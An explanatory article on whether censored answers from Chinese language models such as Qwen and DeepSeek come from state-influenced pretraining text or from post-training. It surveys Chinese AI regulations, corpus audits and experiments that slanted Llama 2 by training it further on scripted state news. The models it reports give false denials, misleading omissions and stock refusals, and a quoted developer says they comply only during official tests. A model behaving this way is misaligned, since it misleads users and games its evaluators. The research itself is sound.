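# Do pro-government answers in Chinese language models come from the pretraining corpus or from post-training?

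## Two ways a model can come to repeat the government's position

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Chinese companies build several of the most widely used models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and the start-up DeepSeek's models of the same name. Many are free to download. When asked about Taiwan, Xinjiang or the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, these models often decline to answer or answer much as a Chinese government spokesman would.

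Chinese language models learned from web text that the Chinese state had already censored and filled with its own media, so they may reproduce the balance of views in that text. Their developers may also have taught them during post-training what to say and what to avoid. Both may contribute to a given answer.

When asked, Qwen denied that China has forced labour camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang, in the country's north-west. Its answer used Beijing's "vocational" wording for the camps, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2 October 2026). Alibaba may have deliberately trained Qwen to answer that way, or the denial may have been the most common answer in the text Qwen learned from.

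### What each stage of training can contribute

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer assembles a pretraining corpus, mostly web pages, and software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. This sum is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows each context in the corpus, whether or not the text is true.

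A censored corpus can therefore affect a model through what it leaves out. If no page in the corpus reports that the state detained Uyghurs, the model has nothing to learn it from. Pan and Xu (2026) argue in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that, after decades of censorship, Chinese digital text is largely missing information about protest and other collective action, and that models trained on this text have the same gap.

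A model can also repeat the government's position because that position appears more often in the corpus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of Chinese-language pages about the Xinjiang sites call them vocational training centres and 5% call them internment camps. A well-trained model will roughly reproduce those odds, and a chatbot usually gives one of its more probable answers, so the user will nearly always read about vocational training even though the model also contains the fact about internment camps. The developer need not be Chinese. Fortune (2026) reports on a peer-reviewed study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China.

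The odds also depend on context, especially language. English pages about Xinjiang include much more foreign reporting than Chinese pages do. A model trained on both learns both accounts, and the wording of a question helps determine which one it gives.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than really answering questions. Given the question about the camps, it might continue as if the question appeared in a newspaper interview, in a foreign ministry briefing or at the top of a forum thread, so ten attempts could produce several incompatible accounts.

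Post-training turns the pretrained model into the released model, which people can talk to. In fine-tuning, people or other models write suitable replies to many prompts, and the model trains on those replies with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several replies to a prompt, a person or a second model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it comes last and directly affects how the model answers questions.

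Developers can use post-training to teach refusals. If enough training examples pair questions about Xi Jinping with a stock apology, the model will give the same apology to similar questions outside those examples. Developers can teach set answers in the same way, by writing the government's line on Xinjiang into the example replies.

Post-training can also make a model favor one of the accounts it learned from the corpus. If the corpus held both foreign reporting on Xinjiang and the official denial, a developer may be able to make the model repeat the denial just by rewarding answers that are positive about China, without writing anything about Xinjiang. Both stages would then contribute to the answer, since the wording would come from the corpus and post-training would lead the model to choose it.

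### One question, four replies

A refusal is a reply that declines to answer or changes the subject. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported, in an article carried by lider.media (2024), that Alibaba's chatbot resorted to the reply "I haven't learned how to answer this question yet". When a model responds to the camps question this way, post-training is the most obvious explanation, because web pages seldom consist of an AI assistant declining to answer. But pretraining could also produce such replies, since recent web text includes chatbot transcripts and news archives contain many examples of officials avoiding questions.

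Qwen's reply was a denial in official terms. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, a DeepSeek model gave a similar reply when researchers asked it about detention camps for Uyghurs, claiming there was no evidence that the camps existed. Either pretraining or post-training could produce this answer. Chinese state media have published the denial many times, in English as well as Chinese, so a model can pick it up in pretraining without anyone deliberately teaching it. A developer can also teach it in an afternoon of post-training.

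Another possible reply describes job training, rising incomes and the campaign against terrorism in Xinjiang but leaves out the key fact that the state locked people up. Every sentence in it might be accurate. Pan and Xu recorded a similar omission when they asked a Chinese model about internet censorship. It replied that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. A gap in the corpus would explain such an answer, and so would post-training that rewarded pleasant, uncontroversial replies. Replies that omit facts are the hardest of these to score, because the grader has to know what is missing.

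Finally, a model might give a sourced factual answer. A careful answer would separate the detention camps from the state's labour-transfer schemes, name the people who documented each, and add that Beijing rejects the charge. Semafor's article gives a shorter example from a model that the American firm CTGT trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. The new model replied that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Knowledge of this kind usually comes from pretraining, unless the chatbot has just searched the web. A factual answer is therefore better evidence about origins than a denial, because it shows that the corpus almost certainly included the fact.

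The denial and the omission are both examples of pro-government framing, meaning a substantive answer that adopts the Chinese government's claims, terms or omissions. The distinction between framing and refusal matters for reading the research because a study that counts refusals will record Qwen's denial as an answered question.

The wording of a reply usually doesn't show whether it came from pretraining or post-training. Pan and Xu found a Chinese model describing Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The model could have invented this because its pretraining corpus contained too little about Liu, or because post-training had steered it away from the true answer. Another Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that there was no official information in China indicating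 that he was one, and reminded the user that China is a country ruled by law. The model could have learned this bureaucratic phrasing from official web pages during pretraining, or from example replies written by a compliance team for post-training.

The two explanations lead to different predictions beyond a single reply. If the corpus lacked the fact, the base model should lack it too, in any language and however the question is phrased. If post-training hid the fact, the base model should still be able to produce it. Telling the two apart therefore requires access to the corpus or the base model, or an experiment that changes the training.

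### The law presses on both stages

Knowing what Chinese law demands of developers does not settle it either, because the law reaches the corpus as well as the answers.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. A plain yes to the question about the camps could violate the clause on the nation's image. Article 7 requires providers to carry out pre-training and "optimization training", which corresponds to post-training, lawfully and with data from lawful sources. When a provider finds that its service has generated illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output and correct the model by further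 training, which in practice means more post-training. Under Article 17, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. According to official statistics cited by Pan and Xu, 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

The Measures give little detail about what the assessment involves. TC260, a committee on cybersecurity standards, supplied more in February 2024, in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, described that document as the yardstick for the Article 17 assessment. A national standard of the same name, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence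 Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it.

The 2025 standard requires providers to screen the corpus in two steps. A provider must first sample each source, which may be a web domain or a ready-made dataset, and leave out the whole source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes harm to the national image and incitement to separatism. The provider must then filter what remains with keywords, classification software and manual checks. A human rights group's website would probably fail the first step and be excluded entirely. A foreign newspaper might pass because most of its pages have nothing to do with Xinjiang, but the filter would then probably remove its reporting on the camps.

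A corpus that meets the standard could still contain material the standard is meant to exclude. Under its assessment method, a provider checks at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96 per cent must be clean, and then at least a tenth of all the data by software, of which 98 per cent must be clean. Two per cent of a trillion-word corpus is 20 billion words. It is unknown how much of that would concern Xinjiang, but a model can learn a fact from far less text. TC260-003 had the same thresholds and also barred the use of any information that China's cybersecurity rules block, a clause missing from the training-data section of the 2025 text.

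Regulators treat fine-tuning data in much the same way. The same two agencies' draft *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024) sets out separate duties for pre-training and fine-tuning data and would require providers to filter both. It places particular emphasis on fine-tuning examples written by another AI model.

A provider must then test the model's output by building a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, putting at least 1,000 of them to the model, and showing that at least 90 per cent of the answers are free of those risks. A refusal and a pro-government answer count equally toward the 90 per cent, because neither contains anything forbidden.

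The standard penalises excessive refusal, particularly on questions about China. The provider needs one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The Financial Times article describes the 5 per cent cap as applying to questions posed to a model in general, but the standard applies it only to the bank of questions to be answered. A developer fails if its model refuses too many of those questions or criticises the government too often in answering them, so to pass, the model must mostly give answers that the government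 finds acceptable.

It is less clear whether a question about Uyghur camps belongs in that bank. Ethnicity and the national image are on the list of subjects a model must discuss, but separatism and harm to the national image are on the list of risks. Providers write the banks themselves, so they could train the model to give an approved answer or, if they are more cautious, to refuse the question.

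Reporting from inside the industry suggests that companies both shaped their models' answers and blocked some questions. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, a repost of a Financial Times article, describes engineers who had to make models give politically correct answers to questions such as "Does China have human rights?". By the account of people who worked on it, this was post-training or filtering aimed at framing. The article also quotes a developer in Shanghai who said that models have to respond during the official tests but that nobody pays attention once they go live. The pressure towards framing is therefore strongest during the test, and some companies accordingly imposed a blanket ban on questions about Xi. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, as reproduced in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, that the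 regulator wanted each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. Roughly half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The 2025 standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how enforceable its stricter measures are. The standard places its sampling methods and refusal thresholds in an appendix "for reference", although the main text requires models to answer everything that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to elicit illegal content. The regulator has at least tried to enforce its rules. Pan and Xu quote its report on a campaign from April to July 2025, during which the developer Baichuan dropped questionable data sources and tightened its rules for web crawling, while other companies improved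 the software that blocks politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu found more refusals and more inaccurate answers in Chinese models than in foreign ones, but they caution that their comparison does not establish regulation as the cause.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits them to services for the public in mainland China, and anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no provision in them on publishing a model's weights. A company could therefore, in principle, release an unrestricted model abroad. But it would then have to post-train and maintain two versions, and it is cheaper to publish the one that has to pass the tests at home. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why a model that Americans download for free repeats the Chinese government's position on the camps.

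### Filters outside the model

Some censorship comes from neither stage of training. A company that offers a chatbot through its website or app can check questions before the model receives them and answers before the user sees them, and show a stock refusal instead. It can also add hidden instructions to every conversation. The 2025 standard requires providers to screen what users type, using keywords and classification software, and to suspend users who keep entering offending text. TC260-003 was more specific, setting the limit at three offending inputs in a row or five in a day.

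The 2025 standard tests what the model produces directly, before any other processing. On paper, then, a company could not pass by adding a strict filter to an unrestrained model, which is one more reason to expect the censorship to be in the model's weights.

Filters on hosted chatbots make it hard for researchers to tell what comes from the model itself. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three hosted Chinese chatbots, with questions in simplified Chinese and accounts set to New York. All three reproduced official rhetoric word for word on the legitimacy of one-party rule. This is good evidence of what users of those services get, but it cannot show how much of it came from the models. According to anoni.net, the public research project SpeechMap found broad censorship in the downloadable Qwen3 models and an unusual number of errors from Qwen-Max, which Alibaba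 offers only as a service. SpeechMap interpreted the errors as an extra layer of censorship on top of the model. Running a downloaded model on one's own computer removes that layer, so any remaining slant comes from pretraining or post-training.

With its refusals removed, such a model gives the answer it would have given if it hadn't been refusing. For the question about the camps, that answer could be what foreign media reported or the government's claim that the camps provide vocational training.

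## What audits of the training text have found

When a model does not refuse a question, its answer depends partly on its pretraining text. Researchers have searched large collections of Chinese text for passages the government wrote and, with less success, for places where its censors removed text.

### Two encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) raised the problem of censored training text before chatbots were popular. It compared two encyclopedias that developers commonly used to train software to process Chinese. Volunteers write Chinese Wikipedia, anonymously if they like, and their edits appear at once. The Chinese government has blocked it continuously since May 2015. The search company Baidu owns the mainland substitute, Baidu Baike. Baike's editors must register under their real names, and Baidu reviews every edit before publication. On pages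 about national leaders, politics or the military, editors may cite only government outlets such as the news agency Xinhua. By 2019 Baike had 16 million entries, about sixteen times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, so developers who wanted a lot of Chinese text had good reason to choose it.

Yang and Roberts worked with word embeddings, a forerunner of today's language models. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, 300 in this case, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Another research group had trained embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. For a word t, such as "election", Yang and Roberts calculated

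s(t) = mean cos(t, p) − mean cos(t, q)

where p runs over a set of positive words and q over a set of negative ones. The cosine is close to 1 when two words have similar lists, so a higher s(t) means that the word appears in more favourable contexts.

The first comparison scored words by how close they were to terms from the Party's own propaganda themes, with stability and prosperity as positive and chaos and decline as negative. Words for freedom, democracy and collective action scored half to two-thirds of a standard deviation lower in the Baike embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones, and words for the Communist Party scored about one standard deviation higher. With a general dictionary of praise and blame, the gap for the Party grew to 1.39 standard deviations, but the gap for freedom disappeared. Baike apparently linked freedom with disorder but not with negative words in general. The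 *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, differed from Wikipedia by about as much as Baike did.

Yang and Roberts then used the embeddings in a classifier that labels news headlines as positive or negative. They trained it on headlines from a hand-labelled sample of 5,000 and tested it on Google News headlines that contained their political words. Only the embeddings changed between versions. Accuracy was similar, and the best of three designs labelled 82.8 per cent of headlines correctly with Baike's embeddings and 81.6 per cent with Wikipedia's. But the two versions made different mistakes. All three designs rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively with Baike's embeddings than with Wikipedia's, and headlines about figures the Party admires more positively. One Baike version marked "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative,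 while its Wikipedia counterpart and the human coders marked it as positive. Yang and Roberts found no consistent difference for headlines about surveillance, historical events or the Party itself.

The embeddings in this experiment correspond roughly to pretraining, and the labelled headlines to post-training. Changing the corpus changed the output even when the labels were identical. But the labels came from a general sample of news, whereas a developer who wanted to remove or strengthen the slant would choose political headlines and label them accordingly. Yang and Roberts also warn that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from that of other differences between the two sites, such as who chooses to write for them.

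### State text on the open web

In *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* study, Waight, Yang and colleagues measured how much Chinese web text repeats wording from state-coordinated media. They searched CulturaX, a public dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. The Chinese part of CulturaX holds 189.5 million documents.

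To recognise state-coordinated media, the researchers used two collections of examples. The first contained 530,694 articles published in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. Some of the researchers had earlier traced these articles to scripts from the central government. The second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries approved news. Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, developed the app, reportedly with the Party's Publicity Department.

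Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so software first split each document into words. Waight and colleagues listed every five-word sequence in each document and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 0 when two documents share no sequence. They counted a web page as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against any article in either collection. Two documents with 500 distinct sequences each would score 0.2 if they shared 100 of them (100 / √(500 × 500) = 0.2). To check the threshold, two research assistants read sampled pairs of web pages and scripted articles. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86 per cent involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

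About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent and was highest for plenums of the Party's Central Committee. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The rates for political documents matter more for a model's answers than the overall rate, because a model answering a question about a plenum draws mainly on text about plenums.

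These figures still don't measure the balance of views. Most of the matching pages share only some passages with a state article, and a page that doesn't match may make the government's case in other words. The keywords covered leaders, institutions and the economy, with football and the weather for comparison, so the study gives no figure for pages about the Xinjiang camps, Taiwan or Tiananmen.

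The count also depends on what qualifies as state text. When Waight and colleagues compared a sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and the transcripts of state television's evening news, match rates rose for every keyword, including football and the weather, presumably because Xinhua reports on both. Match rates also vary among the five web-crawl datasets that make up CulturaX. The highest was 2.1 per cent, in mC4, according to the project's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data*.

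Princeton University's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2026) publicised a different figure, that state-scripted news was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. The news was counted by matching its wording, but Wikipedia was counted by web address, which misses copies on other sites. Only 0.04 per cent of the Chinese documents came from Wikipedia's own site, but Waight and colleagues found its articles in 0.13 per cent when they matched them by wording. Using that share gives a fairer ratio of about 12.

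### Where the official wording turns up

Only 12.2 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64 per cent of all Chinese documents. Waight and colleagues checked against a list of 3,383 mainland news sites and think they probably missed some. Still, the matches were spread very widely, and the top site accounted for just 4,059 of the 3.1 million matches. The ten sites with the most matches included Xinhua, the *People's Daily* and a site owned by the Party's Beijing committee, but also a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels.

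Some of these pages reprint articles that newspapers were ordered to carry. Waight and colleagues think it is probably more common for official phrasing to spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering each copy. If so, a developer who blocked state media web addresses would remove only a small part of the official wording.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 sites known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325 of them. But they did not report how much text they found, and in an archive of more than 250 billion pages, a site can appear with very little text.

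In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb datasets, which also derive from Common Crawl, for every page from a list of state media addresses. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. State media supplied only 0.2 per cent of the Chinese-language pages, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two results can be reconciled, although the datasets differ and Li and colleagues counted news outlets but not government sites. In CulturaX, the matches on known government and news sites make up about 0.2 per cent of all Chinese documents (12.2 per cent of 1.64 per cent), and the other matches are on sites that a list of addresses would miss.

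Li and colleagues also found 2.35 million English pages from Chinese state outlets, counting a page once for each crawl that captured it. A pro-government answer in English is therefore not by itself evidence of post-training.

They found that state media supplied 17.8 per cent of all Uyghur pages, and that outlets whose governments control their editorial line accounted for 58.5 per cent of those. This is not Beijing's share, because the dataset puts outlets funded by the US government, including Radio Free Asia, in the same category. It does show how little other text there is in Uyghur. With so few web pages, one government's outlets can make up a large part of what a model learns from.

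### Phrases that models complete from memory

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so in January 2025 Waight and colleagues tested five of the companies' models indirectly. A language model can sometimes reproduce text that appeared many times in its training data. The researchers used a statistical method to select the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and had it continue with its most probable words.

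A phrase counted as memorised if the model's ending was close enough to the real one. The number of single-character changes needed to turn one ending into the other, divided by the length of the longer ending, had to be below 0.4. If both endings had 20 characters, the model could get up to seven wrong.

The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Many of the state phrases combine slogans about Xi Jinping Thought and the "Four Consciousnesses". Some of the ordinary phrases are equally formulaic, such as the notice websites use to disclaim the views in articles they reprint. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so easy guesses do not explain the result.

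These percentages do not measure how much state media was in the models' training data, because models reproduce only a small part of that data. An earlier estimate for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was about 1 per cent. Slogans also circulate widely, so a model could complete one without having been trained on any of the scripted articles. Waight and colleagues therefore also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models reproduced some of these too. In the results on the project's web page *Memorization Evidence*, which include more recent models, newer and larger models complete more phrases.

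OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to teach their models Party slogans in post-training, so the models probably learned them in pretraining. The same test would be harder to interpret with Qwen, since Alibaba could have used official text at either stage. The test also measures recitation rather than opinion, so a model that can finish a sentence about the Four Consciousnesses might still describe the camps as foreign reporters do. Waight and colleagues excluded completions that the models refused to give, on average 63 of the state phrases and 40 of the ordinary ones, so refusals had little effect on the rates.

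### Text that is missing

These counts cover text that the state added to the web. Censorship also removes text, which a search for shared wording cannot detect. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "sanitized content" for what remains after deletion, alteration and self-censorship. A forum thread about Xinjiang could contain nothing from state media and still be sanitised, because moderators had deleted critical replies or potential critics had decided not to post.

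Researchers can look for gaps in a censored source by comparing it with an uncensored one. Yang and Roberts report that Baidu Baike had no page for the "June 4th Incident", the usual Chinese name for the Tiananmen killings, or for the activists Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi. Chinese Wikipedia covered all three. When Yang and Roberts tried to create entries for Wu'erkaixi and the "June Fourth Movement", Baike returned an error, which is strong evidence that it blocked particular titles. For most missing pages, though, nobody outside Baidu can tell whether the company prevented the entry or no editor tried to create one.

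An audit that scores only the tone of the text can also mistake sparse coverage of dissidents for fair coverage. Yang and Roberts expected Baike's embeddings to associate dissidents with negative words more strongly than Wikipedia's did. They found this with the propaganda words, but the opposite with the general dictionary. They think Baike contained too little about these people for the embeddings to form clear associations. Of 18 such figures, 12 had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baike, even though Wikipedia was a sixteenth of the size.

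Censorship has also affected Chinese Wikipedia, the uncensored source in the comparison. Earlier research that Yang and Roberts cite found that when China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, contributions fell even among editors outside the block, who had lost much of their audience. Chinese Wikipedia is therefore smaller than it would have been without censorship, and a comparison with it probably understates what is missing.

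Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier on 587,819 Baike articles and a copy of Chinese Wikipedia to recognise sanitised text by its general character. It distinguished Chinese state media from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* with 91 per cent accuracy on news that was not in its training data. Such a classifier could estimate how much of a corpus resembles censored writing, but they used it on models' answers instead. It could not identify the facts that censors had removed.

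Critical reporting can also disappear from a corpus without censorship. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets' share of the English state-media pages in FineWeb rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because editorially independent public broadcasters, a category that includes the BBC, barred web crawlers from their sites. The number of pages from these broadcasters fell several-fold from 2024, while the number from controlled outlets fell far less. The percentages depend on how outlets are classified, and labels from 2022 give a rise from 33 to 82 per cent. All state media made up only about 0.2 per cent of English pages in 2025, so the direct effect on a model may be small. But Waight and colleagues expect the same pattern among private newspapers, which charge readers and have begun to sue AI companies, while state outlets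 often give their articles away.

### The corpora of Chinese developers

None of these audits examined the pretraining corpora of Qwen, DeepSeek or GLM (from the Beijing company Zhipu). CulturaX is a rough guide to them at best. It is drawn from Common Crawl and includes Chinese-language sites that the government blocks. A developer that screened its sources as the 2025 national standard requires would drop many of those sites, so official wording would make up a larger share of the remaining political text. But a developer might also discard much of the official prose as repetitive, or offset it with English text.

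The method of filtering also affects what a base model learns. Chinese AI companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an analysis by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia. The lists are secret but most likely include the names of top leaders, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. If a company deleted every page that contained a listed word, it would lose the government's denials about the Xinjiang camps along with the foreign reporting, and its base model would know little about the subject. If it excluded foreign news sites and kept the domestic ones, the denials would stay and the base model would learn a pro-government framing. The published rules allow either method.

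Even a complete list of the documents in Qwen's corpus would show only what the model could have learned. Developers can give some sources more weight than others during pretraining, and post-training can favour an account that was rare in the corpus. A count also cannot show whether 1.64 per cent of documents, or 24 per cent of those on one subject, is enough to change an answer. Testing that requires changing the text and comparing the resulting models, as Waight and colleagues did when they trained an American model further on the scripted articles.

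## Experiments that train a model further on Chinese state media

An ideal test would train two large models from scratch on corpora that differed only in how much state media they contained. That is too expensive for university researchers, and AI companies keep the details of their training secret. Waight and colleagues therefore took a base model that anyone can download, continued its pretraining on Chinese text they chose, and compared the resulting model's answers with the original's.

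### Three sets of Chinese text

The experiment used Llama 2 13b, a model with 13 billion weights made by the American company Meta. It is small enough to fit on a single graphics processor but large enough to write coherent answers. Meta had pretrained it on very little Chinese text, so its pretraining data probably included almost no Chinese state-coordinated media.

The researchers prepared three sets of 41,517 documents each. The first contained news articles scripted by the central government. The second contained unscripted articles from the same pool of 46 state-controlled newspapers, each matched to a scripted article by year, approximate length and broad topic, such as local politics or business and finance. The third was a random sample of Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, excluding pages that shared much wording with state-coordinated media.

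Without the second set, it would be hard to interpret a change in the model's answers, because a model trained on thousands of articles about Party congresses might answer differently from one trained on articles about shopping and hairdressing, whoever wrote them. The matching is rough, since two articles on local politics can be about very different events. The researchers also had to drop 6,034 scripted articles, 12.7 per cent of their sample, mostly because there were too few unscripted articles of the same kind.

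For each set, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens to predict the next token, as in ordinary pretraining. To save computing time, they used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A. Here B had 32 columns and A had 32 rows, so together they held far fewer numbers than W. The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples.

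Each saved copy was still a base model, so the researchers fine-tuned it to answer questions, using 6,706 general-purpose instructions with model answers, mostly in English. The baseline was the original Llama 2, fine-tuned on the same examples without any extra pretraining.

### What the win rate measures

Every version answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, such as whether the country's courts are trustworthy, whether it is a democracy, and whether Mao Zedong did more good than harm. None of the questions mentions Taiwan, Xinjiang or the Tiananmen killings.

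OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each answer with the baseline's answer to the same question and picked the one that reflected more positively on China. The result is the win rate:

win rate = (questions on which GPT-4o picked the further-trained model's answer) / 144

A win rate of 50 per cent means GPT-4o picked the two models equally often, so the extra training made no overall difference. At 80 per cent, it picked the further-trained model on about 115 of the 144 questions. Waight and colleagues call this the win rate over the base model, although their baseline had also been post-trained.

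The win rate measures how consistently the answers moved in the government's favour, but not how far. If both models called Xi an autocrat and one also briefly praised the economy, that one would win. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as positive or not, and scripted news again raised favourability the most. In their separate study of commercial models, they checked GPT-4o's choices against human labels, and correcting for its errors barely changed the estimates. Both measures concern framing, and neither measures how often the models refused to answer.

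### What the extra text did to the answers

All three sets of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. The win rate was almost 80 per cent after the first 6,400 examples of scripted news, which contained at most 3.3 million tokens. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the project's website, gives the same figure and lets readers compare individual answers.

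The researchers illustrate the effect with the question "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese. Each of the three further-trained models in the table was trained on all 64,000 examples.

| Version of Llama 2 | Answer, in English translation |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no extra pretraining | Yes. Power is "concentrated in the central government". |
| Scripted news | No. The socialist system is democratic and "fully reflects people's democracy". |
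| Unscripted state-controlled news | No. China is "a unitary socialist state" with a hybrid political system. |
| Ordinary Chinese web text | Yes. The state is autocratic and the Communist Party leads the government. |

The results were less orderly when the researchers asked whether China's local elections are fair and just. The baseline model answered yes, to a certain extent. The model trained on scripted news answered yes without reservation and added praise of the government for punishing misconduct. The model trained on unscripted news also answered yes, but added that the rules have many unfair features and that candidates need government approval. The model trained on ordinary web text answered that the elections are fair and, falsely, that China has a multi-party electoral system. Its answer was more flattering than that of the model trained on unscripted news, even though that news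 came from state-controlled newspapers.

It is unclear why training on ordinary web text should make a model's answers more favourable to the government. Much of this text had already been censored, and some official phrasing probably got past the researchers' filter. People who write in Chinese may also view China more favourably on average, even without censorship. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because none of the three sets consisted only of uncensored Chinese, such as Taiwanese newspapers. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is easier to interpret. Both kinds of article came from the same newspapers and years, so a generally favourable view of China among people who write in Chinese would not explain it.

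The extra training changed the model's answers about China much more than its answers to similar questions about Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so it did not make the model more positive about everything.

### How the effect spread to other languages

Waight and colleagues also asked the scripted-news model the questions about China in other languages. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. The languages rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. Japanese, for example, uses many Chinese characters, so training on Chinese news changes how the model handles some of the tokens in a Japanese question. Answers in English also became more favourable, but by less than those in Chinese.

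A corpus can therefore make a model answer differently in different languages, even if its developer never intended this. Slanted text can also affect answers in other languages, so a pro-government answer in English could still come from Chinese text.

### What survived post-training

The three further-trained models and the baseline had the same post-training, which did not teach them what to say about China, so the differences between their answers must come from the extra pretraining. This is direct evidence that corpus text alone can produce pro-government framing. It also shows that the framing can survive post-training, at least when the post-training is short, mostly in English and about other topics.

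When the researchers repeated the experiment with the post-training instructions and answers translated into Chinese, the gap between the further-trained models and the baseline shrank for all three sets of text. They do not explain why. Practice at answering in Chinese may have weakened what the models had picked up from the news, or the baseline's answers may have moved towards those of the other models, since it had the Chinese post-training too. Either way, post-training with no political content changed the size of the effect. A developer that wrote thousands of examples about Chinese politics could presumably change it much more, in either direction.

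Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller Meta model, and reached the same conclusions, including the spread to other languages. Reducing the rank of the LoRA correction from 32 to 8 had little effect on the results.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) also found that further training on political text can shift a Chinese model. It trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI, then measured how often the model adopted a user's position in a debate. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to left-wing users, and the Grokipedia version to right-wing ones. The experiment did not test answers about China, but it suggests that a Qwen model's political leanings are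 not hard to shift with text alone.

### Why Qwen or DeepSeek might differ

The Llama experiments added Chinese news at the end of pretraining. Later text tends to have more influence on a model because each round of training partly overwrites the effects of earlier rounds. In a real corpus, state media is mixed with other text, and trillions of tokens may follow a given article. For this reason, Waight and colleagues say they have shown a plausible mechanism but do not know how closely it resembles commercial training. They repeat this warning in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for general readers in Good Authority.

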